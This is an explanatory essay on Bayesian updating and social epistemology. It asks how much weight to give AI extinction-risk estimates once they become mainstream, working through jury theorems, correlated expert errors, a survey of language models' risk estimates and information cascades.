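# How Much to Update on a Risk Belief When It Becomes Mainstream

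## What the question asks and the tools for answering it

In the second week of September 2026, risk estimates that AI specialists had shared for years reached the general public. A researcher's resignation from the AI company Anthropic set off the news coverage, and within days, as Axios reported in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, millions of people learned that leading researchers put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, 20% or sometimes far more. Someone who first heard those figures that week has to decide what, if anything, to conclude from the fact that so many people now take the danger seriously.

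Mainstreaming is the spread of a belief from a small group to experts, institutions or the general public. Many beliefs about danger have become mainstream, some well founded and some not, so mainstreaming is at best fallible evidence that a belief is true. Judging how strong that evidence is takes probability theory and social epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies how people learn from one another. The answer is a change in credence, which is how probable a person takes a claim to be, on a scale from 0 to 1. Two readers who start from different credences can give the same news the same weight and still end far apart, without either having made a mistake.

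### Four kinds of mainstreaming

"Becoming mainstream" can mean that more people are paying attention. Shammas (2026), in *Parents confront a new fear*, describes a parent who stopped dead on the walk home from school after seeing warnings about AI on social media. It can also mean that more experts have come to believe in the danger, whether or not they say so, or that more people say openly what they believe, as several AI pioneers did according to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. Finally, it can mean official endorsement. *AI minister says he’s worried about risk of human extinction from the technology* (Lynch, 2026) appeared in December 2026, days after the Prime Minister told MPs of a warning that AI could advance beyond human control.

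Any of these can change without the others changing. *Doomsday tech* (AFP, 2026) recalls a 2023 statement asking the world to treat extinction risk from AI as seriously as pandemics or nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and people in the industry signed it, among them the leaders of the main American AI companies. Experts were therefore speaking publicly about the risk some three years before it drew wide public attention. Private belief goes back further. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher already gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly severe. Attention can also reach everybody but persuade only some. YouGov found that worry about AI ending humanity rose among American liberals but not among conservatives between 2023 and 2026. A minister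 may also speak up because voters are anxious, even if no expert has changed position.

A surge of attention is weak evidence because almost anything can start one. In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist and columnist Harford (2026) could not tell why one Anthropic researcher's post provoked such a strong reaction in September ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe). Harford suggested two possible reasons, its timing soon after an AI-powered hack of the company Hugging Face and its cheerful exclamation mark. Only the hack is evidence about AI, and a reader can weigh it directly.

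A shift in private expert belief would be stronger evidence, since experts are the people most likely to change their minds for reasons connected with the facts. But we can observe that shift only through surveys and through what experts choose to say, which depends on their willingness to speak as well as on their beliefs. Official endorsement probably adds the least evidence once the rest is known, because ministers mostly get their views on such subjects from experts and voters.

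### Bayes' rule and the likelihood ratio

The standard rule for changing a credence in the light of new information goes back to Thomas Bayes, an eighteenth-century British cleric. It is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a credence of 10% is odds of 1:9. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) gives the rule in a form that amounts to a single multiplication:

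posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The prior is the credence a person holds before taking the new observation into account, and the posterior is the credence afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how probable the observation is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. In symbols, for a claim H and an observation E:

O(H | E) = [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)] × O(H)

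P(E | H) is the probability of E given that H is true, and O stands for odds. With a prior of 10% and a likelihood ratio of 3, the odds go from 1:9 to 3:9, which is a probability of 25%.

Here the observation E is the spread of alarm. The reader has to estimate how probable it was that alarm would spread this far, among these people, if the danger is serious, and how probable the same spread was if it is not. If those figures are 60% and 20%, the ratio is 3. But if frightening stories about famous industries tend to catch on anyway, the figures might be 90% and 60%. The ratio is then 1.5, and a reader who starts at 10% moves only to about 14%. The spread is weaker evidence of danger in this second case, even though it was more probable if the danger is real. Someone who argues "of course people would be alarmed if this were true" has left out how probable the alarm would be if it were false.

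A large ratio does not guarantee a large credence either. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare give the example of a medical sign that is ten times as common in people with a certain condition as in people without it. Only one person in 15,000 has the condition, so a patient who shows the sign still has about one chance in 1,500 of having it.

The odds form is useful because it separates the prior from the strength of the evidence. People who disagree about the prior can sometimes agree on the likelihoods. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a known objective chance, a known frequency, or a logical entailment would let them do so. Of these, only a frequency could apply to the spread of a risk belief. We would want to know how often beliefs about danger have spread like this when the danger was real, and how often when it was not. The historical cases are limited in number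 and differ from AI in many ways, so any likelihood ratio will be a judgment with a wide margin of error.

### Experts who answer with a percentage

Bayes' rule applies to claims that are true or false. An expert who puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% has not made such a claim, because the estimate would not be wrong just because no catastrophe came. The psychologist Philip Tetlock handles vague forecasts by tying them to an objective measure, setting a deadline and waiting, which Harford calls not wholly satisfactory when the forecast is the death of all humans. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and neural network pioneer, has called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

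The figures in circulation don't all concern the same event, so averaging them would combine answers to different questions. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put more than 10% on AI killing all humans within a decade. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Axios that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which could include many outcomes short of extinction. AI forecasters in a project that involves Tetlock put less than 5% on AI killing roughly a billion people by 2050.

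Other people's probabilities combine in unintuitive ways, even for one well-defined event. With a single expert, you can simply adopt their credence. The philosopher Brian Weatherson defines regarding someone as an expert on a claim this way: you would adopt their credence if you learned it and nothing else. A second expert makes this harder. In *Updating on the Credences of Others*, Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016) argue that two people's credences sometimes support each other, so that both people should end up with a higher credence than either started with. They call this effect synergy.

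Suppose, for example, that 1% of patients have a disease, and two doctors who have each run a separate test both put a patient's chance of having it at 10%. Each test has moved the odds from 1:99 to 1:9, a factor of 11. If the tests err independently, together they multiply the odds by 121, to 121:99, which is a probability of about 55%. If both doctors had instead read the same test result, the probability would still be 10%.

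AI experts have weighed arguments and early evidence about AI systems, much of it shared, and reported how alarming they find it. None of them has data from the future, so they are little like doctors who have each run a separate test. Multiplying their odds of catastrophe together as though each had made an independent measurement would be a mistake. It is better to use their reports to update a claim about what the evidence supports.

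The serious-risk hypothesis, or H, is that an ideal judge with today's evidence would put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe at 10% or more. "Catastrophe" means human extinction or permanent disempowerment, the lasting loss of humanity's control over its own future. The ideal judge is the limiting case of Weatherson's expert, someone whose credence a reasonable person would adopt without adjustment. H is true or false now, unlike a probability estimate of 10%, and the alarm of real, imperfect judges can be evidence for it.

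A reader who has a credence in H can convert it into a chance of catastrophe by taking a weighted average:

P(catastrophe) = P(H) × P(catastrophe | H) + P(not-H) × P(catastrophe | not-H)

Suppose catastrophe has a 20% chance if H is true and a 0.5% chance if H is false. If the probability of H is 10%, the overall chance of catastrophe is 2% plus 0.45%, or about 2.5%. If the probability of H is 30%, the overall chance is 6% plus 0.35%, or about 6.4%. The table applies a likelihood ratio of 3 to four readers with different starting probabilities.

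| Credence in H before | Credence in H after | Chance of catastrophe before | Chance of catastrophe after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.9% | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| 10% | 25% | 2.5% | 5.4% |
| 50% | 75% | 10.3% | 15.1% |
| 90% | 96% | 18.1% | 19.3% |

The same news moves the undecided reader's belief by about five percentage points, the convinced reader's by about one, and the sceptic's by less than half a point.

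This two-value model is fairly crude. A judge might say 9% or 11%, and the model puts those on opposite sides of its cutoff, whereas a fuller treatment would spread the reader's credence over every possible figure. No answer can be above 20% or below 0.5%, so a reader who finds either limit absurd would need to change the inputs. The model also keeps the 20% and 0.5% fixed as the belief spreads, although a frightened public might push governments into precautions that make the catastrophe less likely. Its advantage is that anyone can redo the calculation with other numbers.

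### Conditional independence

So far we have treated the spread of the belief as one observation. But it consists of many people's opinions, and how much evidence they provide together depends on whether they are conditionally independent. Two opinions are conditionally independent if, once you know the truth, learning one tells you nothing about the other.

Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that it is snowing across town, and two friends who live there both text you that it is. Each friend reports snow on 80% of snowy days and 20% of dry ones, so one text has a likelihood ratio of 4. If the friends looked out of different windows and their mistakes are unrelated, the ratios multiply to 16 and your credence rises to 64%. If instead both copied the same weather app, the second text adds nothing and your credence rises only to 31%.

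The words "once you fix what the truth is" matter because reliable witnesses agree more often than chance. When it snows, both friends at their windows report snow, and that agreement is harmless. Goldman (2001), in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, credits the philosopher Richard Jeffrey with the point that even slightly reliable sources will fail a plain test of independence, and that only the conditional version is relevant. You should worry if the friends would still agree in reporting snow on a dry day.

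Goldman also gives the arithmetic for a second believer. If X and Y both believe a claim, the likelihood ratio for the pair is the ratio for X's belief multiplied by this factor:

P(Y believes it | X believes it, and it is true) / P(Y believes it | X believes it, and it is false)

If Y is as likely to agree with X when X is wrong as when X is right, the factor is 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence. This holds even if Y agrees with X only 40% of the time, as long as the 40% is the same in both cases. Y's agreement can still add evidence without full conditional independence. Goldman's example is a critic who hears X's reasons, thinks of objections that X never considered, finds answers to them and only then agrees. The critic came to the belief partly through X but was still in a position to catch some of X's mistakes.

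The philosopher Zach Barnett offers a test that is easier to apply from outside, which is whether you could have predicted the agreement. If you could have been certain beforehand that twenty thinkers would all reach the same conclusion, whatever it was, their shared belief is only as much evidence as one thinker's belief.

### The danger and the case for looking into it

When a risk belief becomes mainstream, that can also affect whether the danger seems worth investigating, which is a separate question from how likely it is. In October 2026, the mathematician Gowers (2026) explained in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* a decision to join the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. Gowers was less worried than the institute's founder but joined because "I don't really know how much I ought to be worried about it", and considered that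 uncertainty reason enough given the stakes. By the post's arithmetic, if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation.

*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that urgent investigation is warranted if there is even a 1% chance of developing, within a decade, technology that we could not be confident humanity would survive. This condition is easier to meet than a 1% chance of catastrophe, so the sceptic in the table's top row, who puts catastrophe at 0.7%, could well have had reason to look into the matter before September 2026, as could everyone in the rows below. For such readers, the news may change their estimate of the danger without changing what they ought to do about research.

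Scarce attention weakens the case for investigation. Harford complains that AI is distracting people from nuclear war, pandemics and financial meltdown, and dangers other than AI will also meet a 1% threshold. When a danger becomes mainstream, a reader who hears that thousands of capable people have started to study it may reasonably become more worried but also see less need to join them.

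## How much each extra believer adds when opinions share a source

Two friends' reports about the weather count as two pieces of evidence if they looked out of different windows, but only as one if they copied the same weather app. Most experts who come to share a belief about a danger fall somewhere between these cases, because they have read many of the same books and talked to many of the same people. To work out how much their agreement should count, it helps to start with the case of full independence, which the French mathematician Condorcet studied in 1785.

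### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet's jury theorem applies to a group of judges voting on whether a claim is true. If the judges are all equally likely to vote correctly, with a probability above one half, and their votes are conditionally independent, the majority's chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. If each judge is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time in a group of 11 and about 98% of the time in a group of 101.

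The same assumptions give a likelihood ratio. A yes vote is 1.5 times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false (60% against 40%). A no vote is 1.5 times as probable if the claim is false, so one vote of each kind cancel out. The philosophers Dietrich and List (2004), in *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*, set out the general formula, in which only the margin matters. If v out of n judges vote yes, and each is right with probability p:

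likelihood ratio = [p / (1 − p)]^(2v − n)

The exponent is the number of yes votes minus the number of no votes. With p at 60% and ten more yes votes than no votes, the likelihood ratio is 1.5^10, or about 58, which would raise a reader's credence from 10% to 87%.

The formula gives the same 58 for a vote of 10 to 0 and a vote of 505 to 495. This is correct given the assumptions, but a vote of 505 to 495 is a reason to doubt them. A thousand independent judges who are each right 60% of the time should split roughly 600 to 400 and would almost never come that close to a tie. It is much more likely that the judges are less reliable than that, or that something is influencing many of them in the same direction.

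The formula gives absurd results for large crowds. If 1,000 experts sign a letter calling a danger serious, and we treat each signature as an independent vote and ignore everyone who declined to sign, the likelihood ratio is 1.5^1000, a number with 177 digits. No letter justifies that much confidence. The chapter *Jury theorems* concludes that huge groups are not infallible in almost any real application, and that the classical theorems have misled the debate about democracy.

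### Correlated errors

One way to weaken independence is to let the judges' errors be correlated. Suppose each expert gives a numerical estimate of some quantity, and each estimate misses the truth by an error with variance σ². The correlation between any two experts' errors is ρ (rho), which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. We can think of each error as having a shared part, with variance ρσ², and a private part, with variance (1 − ρ)σ². When we average n estimates, the private parts tend to cancel and the shared part stays:

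variance of the average = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ² / n

An average of m fully independent estimates would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of opinions, which is how many independent opinions would carry as much information as these n correlated ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

As n grows, this approaches a ceiling of 1/ρ. With ρ at 0.3, our 1,000 signatories count as about 3.3 people.

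| Correlation ρ | 10 experts | 100 experts | 1,000 experts | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied estimates whose errors follow a joint normal distribution. They found that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the value of each added source can fall very rapidly. Even a correlation of 0.01, which would be hard to notice between any two people, reduces the weight of a group of 1,000 by about nine-tenths.

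If each effective opinion has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, then 3.3 of them have a combined ratio of about 3.8, which moves a reader from 10% to 30%. This is approximate, because the effective number comes from averaging numerical estimates and the ratio of 1.5 came from counting votes. But that mismatch barely affects the gap between 3.8 and a number with 177 digits.

We could estimate ρ for weather forecasters by comparing their past errors, but nobody has such a record for predictions of human extinction. The 0.3 is therefore only an illustration, and a reader has to guess at ρ from how the experts were educated, whom they talk to and what they have read. That guess matters much more than the length of the list. At a correlation of 0.3, going from 500 signatories to 5,000 adds the equivalent of about a hundredth of an independent opinion, whereas lowering the correlation to 0.1 roughly triples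 the number of independent opinions.

It also matters who joins. Ten experts whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 are worth 2.7 independent opinions. If another 990 people just like them join, the total rises by 0.6. If one equally good judge joins whose errors are unrelated to theirs, the total can rise by 1.0. A single convert from a distant field, with different training and friends, may therefore be better evidence than the next thousand from the field where the belief began. This assumes that the outsider knows as much about the question as the insiders do, which is often doubtful.

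Two people's agreement can be stronger evidence than it would be if their opinions were independent. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett describes two students who are each right five times out of six but disagree with each other as often as those success rates allow. They never make the same mistake, so whenever they agree, they are right. Real experts are never opposed this neatly, but agreement between people who have complementary skills or have long argued with each other still deserves more weight than agreement between two allies.

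### Shared evidence

A correlation describes how often judges err together, but not why. Dietrich and List start from a cause, which is that the jurors in a courtroom all see the same evidence. If the wind blows an innocent person's hair onto the crime scene, the hair may mislead every juror, and adding more jurors won't help. Condorcet's theorem would apply if each new juror brought a new, independent item of evidence. When the evidence is fixed, extra jurors can only help the group interpret it correctly.

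They argue that this breaks conditional independence. If you knew that the defendant was guilty and learned that the first ten jurors had all voted to acquit, you would conclude that the evidence must be misleading and expect the eleventh juror to acquit as well. If the votes were conditionally independent, the first ten would not change your expectation about the eleventh, since you already knew the truth.

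In their model, things can go wrong at two stages. The evidence itself may point the wrong way, even for an ideal observer who interprets it perfectly, and a juror may fail to interpret it as the ideal observer would. Suppose that the evidence points the right way with probability q, whether the claim is true or false, and that each juror matches the ideal reading with probability p. If L is the ratio from Condorcet's formula, the correct likelihood ratio is:

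likelihood ratio = [qL + (1 − q)] / [(1 − q)L + q]

As the margin grows, L becomes very large and the expression approaches q / (1 − q). If the evidence points the right way 70% of the time, the ceiling is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. The table compares the two models with p at 60%.

| Margin of yes votes over no votes | Independent judges | Judges with the same evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.17 |
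| 5 | 7.6 | 1.89 |
| 10 | 58 | 2.26 |
| 20 | 3,325 | 2.33 |
| 1,000 | a 177-digit number | 2.33 |

The first ten judges provide nearly all the evidence that such a group can. A reader who starts at 10% can't get beyond about 21%, however many judges agree. A juror who starts at 50% can't get beyond 70%, so if conviction requires 95%, even a unanimous jury of ten million could not justify it. As Dietrich and List point out, earlier models in which jurors follow opinion leaders or belong to schools of thought mostly slowed the approach to certainty, whereas their model makes certainty impossible to reach.

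Only better evidence raises the ceiling. If q is 90%, the ratio can reach 9. The evidence may also be more reliable when the danger is real than when it is not, or the reverse. The ceiling is then the probability that the evidence points to danger when the danger is real, divided by the probability that it points to danger when the danger is not real. Early evidence about a powerful new technology may look alarming whether or not the danger is real. If the probability of alarming evidence is 90% when the danger is real and 60% when it is not, unanimous alarm among everyone who has studied the evidence gives a ratio of only 1.5.

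This result doesn't apply directly to H, the serious-risk hypothesis, because H is a claim about what today's evidence supports, so misleading evidence can't make it false. Dietrich and List also prove that the majority in a large enough jury almost always matches the ideal reading of the evidence, assuming that jurors misread it independently of one another. Under that assumption, a big majority of AI experts could settle H, though not whether a catastrophe will happen. But AI researchers who learned to think about the danger from the same few arguments may all misread the evidence in the same way. In that case, the shared arguments limit the update as the shared evidence does in the courtroom, and the same algebra applies. If the arguments that persuade a field lead to the right reading of the evidence 70% of the time, no number of converts gives a likelihood ratio above 2.3 for H.

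How closely AI experts resemble such a jury is debatable. Some run their own experiments on AI systems, which produce new evidence that a juror would not have. Others only read the resulting papers and, like jurors, rely on shared evidence. A surge in the number of worried experts is therefore more informative if it follows a run of new experiments than if it follows a successful book.

### Whether followers count

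These formulas treat everyone in the group alike. Philosophers have instead argued about individual followers, people who believe a claim at least partly because someone else does.

Alvin Goldman's example in *Experts* is a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. The followers are as reliable as the guru, because they always give the same answers, but a thousand of them are no better evidence than the guru alone. Likewise, a rumour should not become more credible when you hear it from a fourth person who passed it on uncritically. Under Goldman's rule for a second believer, such agreement multiplies the likelihood ratio by 1. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that we may treat opinions as independent until we have reason to think otherwise. Goldman rejected this because two people in the same field have so often learned from the same third person, even if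 neither has influenced the other.

Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, argues that dependent opinions sometimes add evidence, and gives a qualified defence of counting how many experts hold each view. The main argument for this is that followers can add evidence through their choice of whom to follow. *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, an overview of the dispute by Alves and Posselt, gives the example of people who trust a meteorologist's forecast. If they are good at judging meteorologists, their trust is evidence that this one is reliable, even if they are bad at predicting the weather themselves.

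Suppose you can't tell whether an author is a good judge, who is right 80% of the time, or a useless one, who is right 50% of the time, and you think the two are equally likely. On average the author is right 65% of the time, so the author's belief has a likelihood ratio of 65/35, or about 1.9. Now you meet someone who follows this author, and who defers to good judges 80% of the time and to useless ones 40% of the time. This raises the probability that the author is good to two-thirds, and the likelihood ratio for the claim to 2.3. A second follower who chose the author separately raises the ratio to 2.8. But no number of such followers can raise it past 4, the ratio for an author you know to be good, because they give you evidence only about the author's judgment.

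The example also suggests that Coady and Goldman disagree less than they first appear to. Such a follower is more likely to side with the author when the author is right, because good judges are right more often. The follower's agreement is therefore some evidence by Goldman's own rule. The agreement of the guru's devotees is not, because they would have followed the guru whether or not the guru was right.

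Jennifer Lackey raises a more radical challenge, arguing that there is no good way to define the kind of dependence that is supposed to make an extra opinion worthless. A person who relies on someone else's answer either checks the answer or its source, or accepts the answer blindly. If the person checks, the second opinion adds something. A person who accepts the answer blindly is too irrational to count as the first person's equal, and we can dismiss the opinion for that reason without mentioning dependence.

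Barnett answers with an example in which nobody is irrational and nobody copies. One person judges a chicken's sex by its head movements, and millions of others judge it by its strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and no one ever misapplies them. The one person says a particular chicken is female, and the millions say it is male. It would be a mistake to side with the millions. The odds are even, because the millions were all bound to give the same answer and their method is no better than the other one. This is probably the most useful case in the dispute for thinking about risk, since it shows that people who have never met, and who each reason carefully, can still count as one opinion if they all reason in the same way.

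Barnett's test of whether the agreement was predictable also allows for degrees of predictability. Suppose two students, Beth and Chad, are each right five times in six. Beth's answer alone warrants 83% credence. If Chad agrees after working independently, the answer warrants 96%, but if he copied blindly, it still warrants 83%. In a further version, Chad copies Beth's answer and then checks it, with a 50% chance of finding a mistake if there is one. If we add that he never spoils a correct answer, the answer they agree on warrants 91%.

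Suppose a follower checks a leader's claims before accepting them, always accepts the correct ones, and catches a fraction c of the incorrect ones. The follower's agreement then multiplies the leader's likelihood ratio by 1 / (1 − c). If the follower copies blindly, c is 0 and their agreement adds no evidence. Catching half of the mistakes doubles the ratio, and catching nine in ten multiplies it by ten. A follower who is very good at finding errors can therefore add more evidence than the leader did.

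An expert's opinion can therefore be valuable even if other experts influenced it. Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, points out that an expert who tests a colleague's reasons and is persuaded by them has still decided for herself, though her opinion is no longer statistically independent of her colleague's. Wright criticises an earlier proof by the philosopher Finnur Dellsén that agreement is more reliable among experts who decide more independently. Dellsén assumed that a more dependent group and a less dependent one are equally likely to agree on a claim if it is true. The more dependent group agrees more often overall, so this assumption implies that all its extra agreement is on false claims. If we assume instead that the groups are equally likely to agree on a false claim, the result reverses. Wright concludes that we need to know how a group actually reasons,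 and argues for the value of experts with different skills and background knowledge, who can find different faults in a claim. Identical experts who each decide alone are in effect repeating the same check of the same evidence.

### A researcher persuaded by a book

Suppose a machine learning researcher reads a book arguing that AI will probably end in catastrophe, finds it convincing and says so in public. If you had already taken the author's opinion into account, how much should the researcher's agreement raise your estimate of the risk?

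For Goldman, how much evidence the researcher's conversion adds depends on whether the researcher would have been persuaded even if the author were wrong. Barnett discusses almost exactly this case and compares the probability that a good argument would have convinced this person with the probability that a bad one would have. We should estimate both without using the fact that the researcher was persuaded. If they are 60% and 30%, the conversion has a likelihood ratio of 2. If the author writes so well that the book would convince 60% of such readers whether or not its argument was sound, the ratio is 1 and the conversion adds no evidence.

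Lackey considers two experts who separately read the same new book and accept its claim. A novice who hears from both has more reason to believe the claim than one who hears from only one, because each expert has also drawn on their own expertise. That seems right as long as the experts could have spotted an error. Coady's point applies if our researcher trusted the author instead of following the argument closely, perhaps because the author's earlier predictions about AI had come true. The researcher's change of mind is then evidence that the author is reliable, and it adds little if you had already checked those predictions yourself.

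These replies don't cover the case where the book converts a whole field. If the book were sound, it might persuade each researcher with probability 60%. If it were unsound, there might be a 50% chance that its flaw was one researchers in this field could recognise, in which case it would persuade only 10% of them. Otherwise the flaw would be one their training didn't prepare them to see, such as a mistaken assumption about economics or politics, and the book would persuade 60%, as a sound book would. One convert then has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.35, or about 1.7. Two converts bring it to 1.9. Ten thousand converts bring it to 2, and more would not raise it further, because their agreement rules out the flaws that researchers in the field can recognise but is no evidence against the flaws they can't.

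So Lackey is right that the second reader adds something, but the ten-thousandth adds practically nothing. An economist or a historian persuaded by the same book would add more, by ruling out flaws that the machine learning researchers would have missed. It also matters how many qualified readers finished the book unconvinced. In this example, we would expect a sound book to convince sixty out of a hundred readers, so sixty out of six hundred would suggest that the book has a flaw most researchers can see.

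All this assumes that the researchers read the book separately. If some of them accepted it because their colleagues had, that chain of copying can discard even more information.

### Language models and the 10% answer

A study of AI systems provides an extreme case of agreement that looks independent. In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers for the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" (*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, 2026). The wording came from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 1,321 of whom answered this question. Kauk ran each model five times at every reasoning setting it offered.

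The models' median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of their answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The researchers' median had been 5% and their mean 16.2%, with the middle 90% between 0% and 70%. The standard deviation of the researchers' answers was five times that of the models' answers.

The spread of a group's answers reflects only the private part of each error, because the shared part pushes every answer in the same direction. Close agreement among the 241 models is therefore what we would expect if their errors were mostly shared. Kauk warns that the answers are not independent judgments and likely echo both the training data, including published expert polls, and the choices developers made in aligning the models. In 18% of their explanations, the models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or the like. If we assume a correlation of 0.9 between the models' errors, all 241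 are worth 1.1 independent opinions.

Even that may be too generous for a reader who already knows what AI researchers think. If the models mainly repeat an average of what people have written, a reader who has already counted the expert surveys would count them again by counting the models. This is like Barnett's case of a student who asks three friends for their answers and adopts the most popular one. The student's answer may well be the most reliable of the four, but someone who has seen the other three learns nothing from it. A reader who knew nothing about expert opinion could learn something from asking one model, but almost nothing more from asking the other 240.

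The study did find some patterns that simple repetition would not obviously produce. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher figures. The typical model's estimate rose from 7.0% at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest. Models that reasoned for longer kept about the same best estimate but raised the upper end of their range. More capable models may assess AI's abilities more accurately, in which case their higher figures would be new evidence, or they may just reproduce the more alarming part of the literature more faithfully. Newer models did not give higher estimates than older ones, but their estimates were closer together, which Kauk notes could be because they share more of their training data.

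Kauk suggests that future work could train models on text with the published estimates removed and check whether their answers stay the same, which would help to separate these explanations. If the models still produced an estimate of 10%, it would be harder to dismiss that figure as a repetition of published estimates, though the models would still have learned from many of the same human arguments.

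The cutoff for our hypothesis H is a 10% chance of catastrophe, which is also the median model's estimate. Most of the models would count as supporters of H if the cutoff were 9%, and as opponents if it were 11%. A headline about AI systems agreeing on 10% would therefore be very weak evidence for or against H, even if every model had reached its answer independently.

### The citations in a RAND report

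Shared sources also appear in work by established institutions, which readers often treat as a separate check on what activists and enthusiasts believe. Talking Points Memo's *The AI Panic and the Hunt for Reliable Narrators* recounts how, in October 2026, the journalist Josh Marshall was looking for someone to trust on AI extinction risk. He had already written critically about a circle of thinkers who did much to develop the idea, including the philosophers Nick Bostrom, William MacAskill and Toby Ord and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. A friend replied that the danger could still be real and recommended a report by the RAND Corporation, a think tank with long-standing ties to the US government and military.

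Marshall thought the report's policy proposals were sensible, including checking that new AI systems are safe before companies build or release them and giving public institutions a say. But Marshall wrote that the report's citations were "overwhelmingly" to those same four thinkers and to the institutes that had grown up around them. Marshall called this a garbage-in, garbage-out problem and was left without a source to rely on.

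If Marshall's description of the citations is accurate, it is a reason not to count RAND as a fully independent voice, but it doesn't show that RAND adds nothing. Citing a source doesn't show how hard the writer looked for mistakes in it. Nearly everything written about a field cites its founders, including work by people who examined the founders' arguments closely and would have reported any flaws they found. For example, biologists still cite Darwin, and we don't infer from this that they have taken evolution on trust.

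By the rule for followers who check, RAND's agreement multiplies the founders' likelihood ratio by 1 / (1 − c), where c is the chance that RAND would have caught and reported a serious error in the case for extinction risk. That chance depends on the report's purpose. If RAND examined whether AI could cause extinction, c might be substantial. If it assumed the danger and asked how governments should respond, c is close to zero, however rigorous the rest of the work was. Marshall's account points towards the second possibility, since it mentions "a lot of what seemed like assumptions about existential risk" in the first half or more of the report. A reader could learn more from how RAND handles objections, and whether it draws on experiments by people outside the circle, than from the names in the footnotes.

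Coady's point is a reason to give RAND a little extra weight either way. Its analysts could have relied on other writers, so their choice of these ones is some evidence that the work is respectable. The evidence would be stronger if they had been equally ready to rely on the critics.

A shared source does not count against the belief itself. Suppose someone raised their credence in H because RAND seemed to have reached the same conclusion independently, then discovered that it had only passed on the founders' arguments. They should undo that increase, but they have no reason to go below their original credence unless they also learned something bad about the founders. Marshall thinks the founders reason sloppily and have questionable values. That is a separate charge that needs its own evidence, and if it is correct, the founders' opinion should count for less whether or not RAND cited them.

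## Information cascades and the overcounting of repeated claims

Researchers who read a persuasive book separately can each catch some of its mistakes. If they accept it because their colleagues have, others may never learn what they know about its flaws. In 1992, two economics papers showed that this can happen even when everyone is rational, has useful private knowledge and wants only to reach the right answer.

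In *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, Abhijit Banerjee imagined a hundred people choosing between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Going by reputation, A is very slightly more likely to be better. Each person also has a private tip, and 99 of the 100 tips favour B. The person whose tip favours A chooses first and goes to A. The second person infers the first person's tip, which cancels out their own tip for B, so they follow A's reputation and go there too. The third person learns nothing from the second's choice, since the second would have gone to A with either tip. The third is therefore in the same position as the second and also chooses A, as does everyone after them, and B stays empty.

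### How a cascade starts

An information cascade occurs when people follow earlier choices and set aside what they know themselves, so their choices add no information. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) supplied the standard model. In it, people decide in turn whether to adopt something, but the model applies equally well to people who announce in turn whether a danger is serious.

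Suppose the danger has a 50% chance of being serious. Each person has looked into it and formed a private impression, which economists call a signal, that is right 70% of the time. The impressions are independent of one another, given whether the danger is in fact serious. People announce their verdicts in turn. Each person hears all the earlier verdicts, but not the impressions behind them, and announces whichever verdict is more likely to be right. When the evidence is exactly balanced, people go with their own impression. This tie-breaking rule comes from *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a review of the field by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021; published in the Journal of Economic Literature in 2024).

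Ann speaks first and has only her own impression, so her verdict reveals it. Bob speaks second. If his impression matches Ann's verdict, he repeats her verdict. If not, the evidence is evenly balanced and he goes with his own impression. Either way, his verdict reveals his impression too.

Suppose Ann and Bob have both said the danger is serious. Carol, who speaks third, will agree whatever her own impression, because even a reassuring one would be outweighed two to one. Others therefore can't learn her impression from her verdict. Dan knows this, so he has only Ann's and Bob's verdicts and his own impression to go on, and he repeats the verdict too, as does everyone after him. If Ann and Bob had disagreed, their verdicts would have cancelled out, and Carol would have relied on her own impression, as Ann did.

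Copying therefore starts as soon as one verdict leads by two. Two people agree with a probability of 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%, so a cascade has begun after two people 58% of the time, after four people 82% of the time and after ten people almost 99% of the time. On average, only about 3.4 people reveal what they know. If each impression is right with probability p, the chance that the cascade settles on the right answer is:

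p² / [p² + (1 − p)²]

With p at 70%, this is 0.49/0.58, or 84.5%. Carol and the people after her are right more often than they would have been alone, but if the first hundred people had each announced their own impression, the majority would almost always have been right.

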